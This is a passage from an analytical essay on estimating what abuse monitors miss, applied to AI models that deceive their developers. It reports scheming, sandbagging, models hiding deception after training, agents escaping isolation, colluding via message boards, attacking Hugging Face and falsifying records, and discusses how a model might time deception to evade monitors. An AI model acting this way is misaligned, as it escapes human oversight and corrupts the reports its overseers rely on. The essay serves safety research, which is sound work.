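An AI company can estimate its detection rate for skilled groups by taking a list of those that security firms have identified from traces on victims' computers and calculating the share it had already flagged. This list is probably a better second monitor than another classifier trained on the same prompts. Its detections are more likely to be independent of the company's, because hiding from victims and hiding from the company are different skills.

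The company would have to leave out groups it found through a tip. Otherwise the overlap would include cases that its own monitors had missed, and the detection rate would look too high. It would also have to recognise when two names refer to the same group, or the overlap would be too small and the detection rate would look too low. Groups that hide well from both victims and the company would still be missing.

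### Planting test violations

A service can also create violations itself and count how many the monitor catches. Testers run, say, 200 accounts that break the rules in known ways, mix them with ordinary traffic and don't tell the reviewers. The testers know which accounts are theirs, so no one has to search for the ones the monitor misses. If the monitor flags 150 of them, its detection rate on these tests is 75 percent. If it flags all 200, the rule of three applies again, and its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

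A monitor's measured detection rate depends on which violations the testers plant. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of obvious violations and 30 percent of subtle ones. It would score 82 percent if four in five tests were obvious, but 43 percent if four in five were subtle. A single overall figure therefore means little, and a service would do better to report a separate rate for each kind of test.

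In *SoK*, a review of 248 papers on detecting misinformation, Xiao and Mayer (2023) tested a program designed to recognise false news. The program had been 99.5 percent accurate on one of the datasets its creators used, but it was 73 percent accurate on 100 recent articles from Reuters and 67 percent accurate on 100 from The New York Times. Xiao and Mayer then planted errors in half of the articles by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style the same. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

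All the true articles in the program's training data came from Reuters, so it may have learned to recognise Reuters' house style instead of falsehood. The original test couldn't have revealed this, because its articles came from the same sources as the training data. Only one of the review's papers on news articles tested its method against people trying to evade it, and accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about 50.

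A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. If testers get past a monitor after a week's work, a spy agency probably can too. If they don't, the service has learned only that the methods they tried don't work. Testers who can see the monitor's scores and keep revising their attempts give a better idea of how it would do against a skilled adversary. An adversary's patience is harder to imitate, since few companies would pay testers to behave normally for two years. Published detection rates for monitors of AI models mostly come from planted tests, so they share these limits.

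Some researchers simulate the adversaries as well. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) trains a detector on invented records of accounts that abuse AI services. Because the researchers know the truth about every account, they can hide it from the detector and measure how much worse the detector becomes. They delay the labels, typically by 14 to 90 days, to imitate the time an investigation takes. They also mislabel every session of some accounts, because an analyst who misjudges an account will get all of its sessions wrong. But the researchers chose the error rates by hand, so the simulation can only show what would happen if analysts missed a given share of adversaries. It can't be used to estimate the share they really miss.

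### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Some tax auditors find more evasion than others, and the IRS uses this variation to estimate how much its auditors miss. Feinstein set out the method, called detection-controlled estimation, in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). His 1991 version has two equations. The first uses facts such as income and type of business to predict how much a taxpayer evades. The second predicts what share of that evasion the auditor detects, using the auditor's grade, the complexity of the return and, for auditors with enough cases, the auditor's identity.

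An audit that finds nothing can mean either that the taxpayer was honest or that the examiner missed something:

Pr(nothing found) = Pr(no evasion) + Pr(evasion) × Pr(not detected | evasion)

Feinstein writes a similar expression for audits that did find something, then searches by computer for the values in both equations that make the whole set of results most probable.

Suppose two examiners audit similar taxpayers, and one finds evasion on 40 percent of returns while the other finds it on 20 percent. The first examiner must be twice as good at detecting evasion, but this doesn't show how good either of them is. Perhaps 40 percent of taxpayers evade and the first examiner catches them all, or perhaps 80 percent evade and the first examiner catches half. Feinstein describes one form of the model in which the data determine only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate.

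Other forms do produce separate figures, but those figures come from the assumed shape of the curves. Suppose riskier groups of taxpayers have higher rates of detected evasion, but the rate levels off at 50 percent in the riskiest groups. A model in which nearly everyone evades once the risk is high enough will imply that examiners catch half of the evaders. The detected rates would be the same if evasion itself levelled off at 50 percent and examiners caught every evader.

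In practice, the model assigns a high detection rate to the examiners who find the most and estimates everyone else's rate relative to theirs. Feinstein's estimates for the best examiners ranged from about 75 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the version of the model. Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to examiners known to be outstanding, so that the overall level of the estimates would depend less on the model.

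Feinstein used data from random audits for 1982 and 1985 to estimate that the average examiner detected about half of all evasion. In the model, exaggerated deductions were slightly harder to detect than unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail and most people expect them to be easier to detect. Feinstein called the detection estimates "somewhat troubling" and warned against trusting their absolute levels.

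However, Feinstein's estimate of unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion the IRS calculated with the multipliers from its re-examined returns. Feinstein found this agreement between two different methods reassuring. The agreement is less reassuring about well-hidden income, which could escape both the best examiners and the extra records.

The IRS still uses the method and describes it as an estimate of what its top examiners would have found if they had conducted every audit. For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised estimated underpayment of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The agency thinks the method works reasonably well for most kinds of income, but probably not for income that even top examiners rarely detect, such as income from offshore accounts and digital assets. After the adjustment, people with true incomes above $1 million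 still appear to misreport 4 percent of their income, compared with 8 to 10 percent for everyone else. The IRS says the high earners may be more honest, have more legal ways to avoid tax, or be harder to catch.

An AI company could apply the method by assigning cases to reviewers at random and comparing what they find. If the best reviewers got the most suspicious cases instead, the company couldn't tell whether they found more because of their skill or because of their cases. Rare violations would also require large caseloads, since at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 conversations on average to encounter one violation. And if no reviewer knows what a new abuse technique looks like, comparing reviewers won't reveal it.

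### When a detector learns from past catches

Many monitors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the labels usually come from past enforcement. This creates what researchers call the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the same example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have come back for trial. A program trained on the outcomes of released defendants learns only about the kind of people judges release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the problem, including medical testing, financial auditing and content moderation.

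The problem can be worse in abuse data, because a service may treat every unflagged account as clean, whereas a court knows which outcomes are missing. Adversaries the monitor missed then enter the training data as examples of innocent behaviour. A detector trained on this data learns to ignore that behaviour, so similar adversaries escape and are labelled innocent in the next training set too.

The same labels also distort the detector's scores. Suppose a new detector flags 80 adversaries who are in the log and 20 whom nobody had caught before. The records list those 20 as clean, so the detector's precision appears to be 80 percent, although every flag was correct. A detector that found only the 80 known adversaries would score 100 percent, so a company that compared the two by this measure would choose the worse one.

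A detection rate measured on the log is just as misleading. In World A from the earlier example, the log contains 540 of the 900 ordinary adversaries and 5 of the 100 sophisticated ones. A new detector that catches 98 percent of ordinary adversaries and 5 percent of sophisticated ones will catch about 97 percent of the cases in the log, but only 89 percent of all 1,000 adversaries. Its failure against sophisticated adversaries barely lowers the rate measured on the log, because they make up less than 1 percent of the cases there.

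Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to labelled cases of the kinds that rarely get labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two conditions under which selectively labelled data give a definite answer. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case gets a label must not depend on its true status. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Skilled concealment can break both conditions. If investigators never look at accounts that behave like ordinary customers, they will have no labelled cases of that kind to weight.

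De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling in some of the missing labels with the experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. That seems sensible when the experts are right, but abuse investigators who all overlook the same trick would also consistently agree, and the detector would learn to overlook it.

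### Detectors for influence operations

The loop appears in research on influence operations. Xiao and Mayer found that every paper they reviewed on detecting trolls or bots trained its classifier on published lists of known accounts. Investigators had compiled those lists slowly by hand, often using unpublished intelligence. Methods that started from such a list had reported accuracy above 80 percent at finding similar accounts, but couldn't discover new kinds of malicious behaviour.

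Xiao and Mayer repeated one of these studies, which tested TrollMagnifier, a program that looks for troll accounts on Reddit. Its creators had trained it on accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian trolls. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results, but found that the program used only six features, most of which measured contact with known trolls, such as commenting on the same posts. Only one feature was consistently more than 60 percent accurate on its own. The program in effect detects accounts that mix with known trolls, so a new operation could avoid detection by keeping its distance from them. TrollMagnifier's creators acknowledged that it needs a new list of known trolls for every new task.

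*Automatic Detection of Influential Actors in Disinformation Networks* (2020) reports a similar failure. A classifier trained on 3,151 known accounts and 15,000 others learned the behaviour of past operations and couldn't recognise new ones. The researchers added more examples with a partly automated labelling tool, then checked which accounts Twitter had suspended by March 2020. Suspended and deleted accounts tended to have higher scores. Checking against other enforcement decisions is better than reusing the training list, but Twitter's suspensions also cover only accounts that were caught, so an account that both Twitter and the classifier missed would count as a correct result.

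There is also evidence that detectors can generalise beyond the operation they were trained on. In *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024), a system trained on one Internet Research Agency campaign identified 24,247 of 25,667 accounts (94 percent) from other state-backed campaigns on Twitter. But Twitter had already caught all of these campaigns, and they may resemble one another in whatever way made them easy to catch. The 94 percent is therefore a detection rate for the kind of operation Twitter already knew how to find.

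Researchers in this field often point out the limits of their data. *Beyond Content* (2026) notes that Reddit's labels may lean towards tactics that are easy to identify automatically. The most careful accounts may therefore never have reached Reddit's list. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover data for only 146 of the 944 accounts on the list, and only 96 of those were usable. The accounts that remained tended to be the ones that posted most.

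### Letting some flagged cases through

When a service bans every account it flags, it never finds out what those accounts would have done. To learn this, it can leave a small random share of them active for a while and watch. If 1 percent of flagged accounts stay active and nine in ten of those go on to break the rules, the service can estimate its monitor's precision at about 90 percent without relying on reviewers' guesses. It also sees what adversaries do next, which a ban would have cut short.

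Meta has used a broader version of this idea against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, describe a system that chooses among several responses to a flagged account on Instagram or Facebook, from disabling the account to doing nothing. It usually chooses the response it predicts will work best, but the choice is partly random, so that responses with uncertain effects also get tried. As they explain, a system that always gives an account the same response can't learn whether another would have worked better.

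In a two-week experiment on about 1.1 million flagged Instagram accounts, the system reduced scraping by 59 percent compared with fixed rules. On Facebook, where the existing rules were more sophisticated, the reduction was 4.5 percent. The system also adjusted when adversaries adapted. A new warning screen on Instagram worked well at first, and the system selected it 13 percent of the time. A month later, after some scrapers had learned to get past it, that share had fallen to 4 percent.

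The experiment included only accounts that existing classifiers had flagged with at least 90 percent precision, so it contains no information about scrapers the classifiers missed. Wilson and colleagues also measured scraping with rules that security analysts wrote and software expanded, so a scraper who switched to a method the rules didn't cover would have appeared to stop.

To estimate a detection rate, a service would also have to investigate a random sample of the accounts it did not flag, and reviewers may again fail to recognise the abuse they see. Letting cases through also harms victims, so it may be acceptable for scraping or spam but hardly for child abuse or an attack on a hospital. For serious harms, a service could instead delay the ban by a few hours or limit what the account can do while investigators watch.

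### Searching old logs again

A service that improves its detector can run the new version on old activity to find violators the old version missed. Suppose the new detector finds 300 violators in last year's logs, investigators confirm them all, and the old detector had flagged 180 of them. The old detector's estimated detection rate is 60 percent. This is capture–recapture again, with the new detector as the second monitor, so the estimate is probably too high if both detectors miss the same people.

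A new detector run on old records has an advantage over a second monitor running alongside the first, because adversaries who adapt to today's monitors can't change the traces they left last year. An adversary who took care to get past the old monitor may have done nothing to hide from a technique that didn't yet exist. This advantage mostly disappears if the new detector simply learned from the old one's catches, so a warning sign from a victim or another company is more useful here than one from the service's own log.

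The service must also have kept the data. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days can't run a new detector on last year's activity.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | Adversaries it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of unflagged activity | How many violations the monitor missed, or an upper limit | Reviewers recognise violations, and the sample is large enough | Those who look ordinary to reviewers, and those too rare to appear in the sample |
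| Capture–recapture | The total number of violators | Being caught by one monitor doesn't change the chance of being caught by the other | Those whom both monitors rarely catch |
| Planted test violations | The detection rate for each kind of test | The tests resemble what real adversaries do | Those whose methods the testers didn't think of or couldn't imitate |
| Detection-controlled estimation | What the best reviewers would have found | Reviewers get comparable cases, and the model has the right shape | Those whom even the best reviewers miss |
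| Random let-through of flagged cases | Precision, and what enforcement prevents | The service can recognise later violations | Those whom the monitor never flags |
| Searching old logs again | The old monitor's detection rate, probably too high | The service kept the data, and the new detector finds different things | Those whom both detectors miss, and those whose records are gone |

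## Does the argument carry over to an AI model that deceives its developers?

The argument that services miss sophisticated adversaries concerns adversaries who are different people, so catching a careless one doesn't expose a careful one. An AI company that monitors its own model samples a different kind of population, because millions of conversations may come from copies of a single model. The differences make the company's records better evidence than a social network's in some ways and worse in others.

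Researchers often call the most worrying kind of deception "scheming." *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) defines it as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals (goals its developers didn't intend).

### One catch exposes every copy

Suppose a model deceives its developers in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the monitor catches 1 percent of these cases. In 100 million conversations, the monitor would catch about 10 of about 1,000 cases. The chance that it would catch none is about 1 in 22,000.

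If 1,000 different people had each committed one violation and the service had banned ten of them, it would have learned very little about the other 990. With a model, developers who confirm even one catch learn that every copy may do the same thing in similar circumstances. The log would still overrepresent the model's clumsiest moments, but because the same model also produces the careful ones, catching it in a clumsy moment can help developers discover what it does when it is careful. This weakens the selection effect considerably.

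However, copies of a model can all deceive in the same way, and the monitor may be unable to detect it. The calculation assumes that each violation has an independent 1 percent chance of detection. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common ways to deceive, and that the monitor catches one of them 10 percent of the time and the other nine never. Against a crowd of people who use all ten, its detection rate is still 1 percent, and it will catch somebody. But if every copy of a model uses the same method, there is a 90 percent chance that the monitor never catches any of them. A catch is therefore more informative when the violators are copies of one model than when they are different people, while an empty log is less informative.

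### When ten catches become none

The example also fails if the model chooses when to deceive. It might deceive only where it expects nobody to be watching, which could cut the detection rate to, say, 0.01 percent. Or it might deceive only a few times, when the stakes are high.

| | Violations | Detection rate | Average catches | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
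| All copies use one method | 1,000 | 10% or 0% | 10 | 90% |
| Acts where it expects no monitoring | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Acts only five times | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 95% |

A model can choose when to misbehave more easily than a person can, which strengthens the selection effect. A spy inside a network runs some risk of being caught every week, but a model that behaves honestly in nearly all its conversations leaves no violations in them for a monitor to find. A group of people would also have to agree on when to act, and someone might overhear them. Copies of a model can follow the same rule without communicating because they had the same training.

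But the model has to distinguish tests from real use. *Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of testing AI models, considers a model that usually, but not always, recognises a test. A deceptive model that recognised 99 percent of tests and misbehaved in the rest would fail about ten tests in a thousand, provided the tests offered the kind of opportunity it was waiting for. It could misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it, but it would then pass up many real opportunities too, which would reduce the harm.

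### What developers can do with a model

A developer can come very close to putting a model back in the same situation a thousand times to see what it does, which a social network can't do with a suspect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing its answer and having a new model answer instead. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations and used the method to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. Half of its predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate.

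Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell when it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, but it correctly labelled nearly 100 percent of the traditional tests OpenAI used for comparison.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model deceived its developers once in 10 million conversations, a run of 1.3 million conversations would have only a 12 percent chance of containing an example, and someone would still have to recognise it. Replay works much better once the developers have a suspicious conversation to start from. If the model deceives in 1 percent of replays of that conversation, 300 replays give a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen again.

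Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, had access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models for about six months. In one test, researchers showed o3 a transcript of its own work and asked whether it had deliberately underperformed. o3 wrote in its reasoning that it obviously had, and that nobody was monitoring the reasoning. It then answered that it had not. Human adversaries occasionally put something like this in writing, but a service can't rely on it.

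Reading a model's reasoning is hard. Hobbhahn describes transcripts full of odd words in unclear senses, including one transcript about as long as *Macbeth*, and cases where the model's action had no obvious connection with the reasoning before it. Six people spent several days reading to confirm which cases showed deliberate deception, and applying a strict standard roughly halved the count. A model might also misbehave without reasoning about it in writing. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, raised this possibility in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4. It said the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely.

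Finally, developers can look inside the model. *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recommends altering a model's internal activity during safety tests to suppress its awareness of being tested. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of its use and tests by outsiders. A model that evades one of these checks may still be caught by another, so combining them weakens the selection effect, unless they all depend on the same thing, such as readable reasoning.

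Companies routinely use their current models to design and evaluate the next ones, as Duan and colleagues point out. A deceptive model might therefore help build the tests for its successor, an advantage that human adversaries rarely get.

### Training away the visible kind

Training a model on the deception its developers have caught changes the adversary itself, whereas banning a clumsy scammer from a social network leaves the skilled scammers as they were. The training may make the model better at hiding its deception instead of making it more honest.

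Suppose a model deceives its developers 1,000 times a month, 900 times in a visible way and 100 times in a hidden way. The monitor catches 60 percent of the visible cases and 5 percent of the hidden ones, or 545 in all. The developers then train the model on what they caught. Visible deception falls by 95 percent, to 45 cases, and hidden deception doesn't change. The monitor now catches 32 cases a month, 94 percent fewer than before. The training has cut total deception from 1,000 cases to 145, but more than two-thirds of what remains is hidden, compared with a tenth before.

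The result is worse if training teaches the model to conceal its deception. If training had turned 300 of the visible cases into hidden ones instead of removing them, the model would still deceive 445 times a month. That is about three times as often as if those cases had been removed, but the monitor would catch only 15 more. Duan and colleagues cite experiments in which training taught concealment, and conclude that penalising a model for bad reasoning often teaches it to hide its intent.

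Apollo and OpenAI tried to train deception out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. They rewarded the models for openly refusing a task that they could complete only by secretly breaking a rule, then tested them in 26 quite different situations. The share of covert actions, such as lying or hiding information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

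Hobbhahn gives two explanations for such a result. The models may have learned not to deceive, or they may have learned to recognise deception tests and behave well in them, and the two look the same from outside. After the training, the models stated more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, in about 5 percent of cases. Hobbhahn thinks this very probably can't explain the whole improvement, but may explain some of it. Test awareness also grows without training against deception. In another OpenAI model, it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during training meant only to make the model more capable.

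### Would clumsy deception come first?

If deceptive models are bad at deception at first, developers will catch some of them while the stakes are low. Those early incidents would be a useful warning, as the first clumsy attempts at a new scam are for a service. People have disagreed about this for more than a decade.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that a weak AI might cooperate because appearing friendly gives its programmers less reason to shut it down or change its goals. On this view, good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of honesty, because a deceptive AI would behave well too.

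In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) agreed that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested looking for such turns in AIs less intelligent than people. The LessWrong entry quotes his 2016 argument that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because keeping up lies quickly becomes complicated. Some people call the scenario in which a badly motivated AI gives itself away early a "sordid stumble".

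Early experiments fit Goertzel's picture fairly well. In a test from *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, models worked as personal assistants with a secret task of making the user miss a meeting. To cover their tracks, they had to read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it and then remove the deletion from a log. The models sometimes deleted the email, but they almost never replied to it or cleaned the log. People given the same task always read, replied to and deleted the email, and they often remembered to clean the log.

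More recent models also mislead people in visible ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of AI agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

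But selection would produce that last finding, because an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to get onto the list. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

The essay *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?* uses a selection argument to reach the opposite conclusion to Goertzel's. Developers who catch a model scheming will stop using it, train the behaviour away or show later models that it doesn't work. Scheming that lasts should therefore first appear in models roughly capable enough to get away with it. The essay estimates a 56 percent chance that scheming will arise without anyone trying to produce it. If it does, the essay gives an 18 percent chance that it will start at the weakest of four future levels of ability, and a 72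 percent chance that it will start at one of the two middle levels, which range from a professional researcher to the best human. The author admits that the underlying numbers are based on "vibes".

This argument allows for early warnings, because developers have to catch clumsy schemers before they can remove them. If it is right, though, later schemers won't resemble the ones caught. The argument also depends on developers looking for schemers and responding when they find them. In the essay's estimates, weak schemers are much more likely to arise at careless companies than at careful ones.

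Trust and safety experience supports parts of both views. Facebook could learn from Islamic State supporters' clumsy attempts to evade its fingerprinting of propaganda, but not from their plotting on Telegram. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts in fields such as scams and child safety. The experts expected AI to help attackers get ahead of existing defences at first, and defenders to build better ones later. They were discussing people who misuse AI, and their forecast assumes that defenders will notice the early attacks and have a chance to recover. Those who fear a treacherous turn doubt both assumptions.

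The disagreement depends largely on how long models will be willing to deceive but bad at hiding it. If that period lasts for years, developers can collect many examples and test their fixes, but if it lasts a few months, they may have only one or two ambiguous cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside four large developers plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, which suggests a short period.

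### What would silence mean?

Some researchers think the absence of scheming is already informative. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* notes that DeepSeek's R1 knows a lot about how companies train AI and can reason at length, yet its written reasoning in ordinary training shows no trace of scheming. This is so even though the developers of an early version hadn't pushed that reasoning to look harmless. The essay suggests that models learn mostly from human text, which rarely shows people working hard at maths problems as part of a secret plan, and that later training doesn't move models far from that text. Partly for these reasons, the author estimated a chance of about 15 percent that the first AIs able to speed up safety research tenfold would be scheming, down from a guess that might have been 25 percent in 2022.

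A commenter replied that one OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how to earn reward. The author answered that these examples came from situations that pressured the model to misbehave, and narrowed the claim to regular training. The commenter also offered another explanation of R1's record, that it had no hidden goals and didn't work on tasks long enough for the problem to arise. If so, we can infer little from that record about models that work for days.

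A similar exchange took place under the post *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting*. One participant argued that models were now capable enough that they would at least think about deception if they truly cared about some hidden aim. The other replied that current models had a lot of learned knowledge but little ability to reason in new ways, so the absence of such thoughts was weak evidence against a hidden aim. That reply gets weaker as models get better at solving unfamiliar problems, but so does the assumption that they couldn't hide such thoughts.

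Finding no sign of deception is less reassuring the more likely a deceptive model was to escape notice. Suppose developers think there is a 25 percent chance that their model is deceptive, then monitor it and find nothing. If a deceptive model would have escaped notice 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to less than 2 percent. If it would have escaped 95 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 24 percent. Goertzel and Bostrom could reasonably draw these different conclusions from the same monitoring results.

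OpenAI has something close to such a log. It monitored its internal coding agents for five months and tens of millions of sessions, and no real session triggered the highest level of alert, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests. If there were 30 million sessions and the monitor caught every serious case, the rule of three would put the rate of such cases below about 1 in 10 million. If the monitor caught only 1 percent of them, the limit would be about 1 in 100,000. If the model could recognise and avoid whatever the monitor looks for, the absence of alerts would set no limit on the rate.

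Developers can try to show that a model isn't good enough at deception to have faked its results. Anthropic made this argument in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, writing that it didn't believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. But a deceptive model might also hide its abilities, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*. When a model is weak, tests of its abilities are still more trustworthy than tests of its goals, because consistently faking weakness also takes skill, but ability tests become less trustworthy as models improve.

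This is a reason to study deception now. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests, but that researchers still have a chance to study the problem directly in current models. If developers know what deception looked like in earlier models, and which changes made it disappear, they will be better able to interpret the results when a later model shows no signs of it.

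### What carries over from human adversaries

A deceptive model can adapt as other adversaries do, although the mechanism may differ. A scammer adapts by noticing a ban and trying something else. A model could adapt by reasoning about its monitors, but training on caught cases can also favour hidden behaviour even if the model has no evidence that it was caught. In both cases, a monitor's past success predicts its future success less well once the adversary has had a chance to adapt.

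Independent signals also help catch both kinds of adversary. Lists from foreign banks exposed tax evaders whom auditors had missed, and a test that developers have never used in training may expose a model that has learned to pass the tests they did use. OpenAI could check its monitor against an independent signal because employees sometimes reported their agents' misbehaviour. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported. This is encouraging for deception that employees can notice, but both they and the monitor would probably miss a well-hidden case.

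Base rates don't carry over from scammers to AI models, because the number of scammers on a service depends on things like poverty, policing and how much a scam pays, none of which shows how often training produces a deceptive model. Researchers' guesses about models vary widely. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an essay from Apollo Research, describes how its author first expected something related to scheming in about one in a million ordinary uses of a model, then raised the guess to perhaps one in 10,000 after seeing new experiments. With 100 million uses and a 1 percent detection rate, the first guess implies one catch and the second implies 100.

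Detection rates don't carry over either. Auditors normally caught about a third of corporate frauds, but that rate depends on what executives hide and how auditors read accounts, so it can't be used as a rough estimate of how much deception a monitor of AI models would catch. Kelley and colleagues found that even five kinds of abuse by people differed enough in scale and type of harm to need different defences.

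Counts of AI incidents can't yet replace these figures, because they have selection effects too. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, but that may be only because Anthropic publishes more detail than other companies. Developers that took part in METR's 2026 risk assessment could also withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could remove non-public information about themselves from the published report.

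## What have AI incidents and tests shown about what monitors miss?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations and people during security tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Monitors raised alarms in both cases, but later searches found far more than the alarms had shown. These two incidents, and several that Anthropic found in its old records, let us compare what monitors noticed at the time with what investigators found once they knew what to look for.

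### OpenAI's agents and the message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

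Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It cut off the attackers on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. On July 20, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

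OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a previous message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On July 5, after the agents overloaded a shared service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

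A detection rate based on alerts would count June 27 as a success, because the monitor flagged the right activity and the responders traced it to the right test. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see the significance of the messages. A company that measures only what its monitors flag will miss this kind of failure.

The public first heard that one or two agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). After six days at OpenAI, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

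### What the first transcripts left out

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. So the transcripts selected to show the attack contained only about 25 to 30 percent of it.

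OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts using a simpler rule that included any ExploitGym agent that had used the board that week. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. The check resembles capture–recapture, with the board as the second list. It misses agents that never posted there, though scans of the transcripts suggested that other channels carried little of the traffic.

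With the fuller set, the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. An AI classifier found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. An earlier search for deception had missed it, and the new search still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. Both the data and the search had changed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the discovery.

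The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsifying entries, but they would have found the same whether or not subtler falsifications existed. Wijk and colleagues think extensive falsification is unlikely, because agents that had learned to do it would probably have left some moderately severe cases along the way, and the investigators found none. This argument is fairly good here because the agents shared their progress on the board, but it would be much weaker for an adversary that practised in private.

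The agents were careless about evading detection. They discussed their cheating freely in their written reasoning, and they falsified records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check their work. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. But they had to rely on AI to read most of the material, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

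Much remains unknown because OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13. Greenblatt (2026) points out in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that this left out the message boards agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also didn't assess whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

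### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

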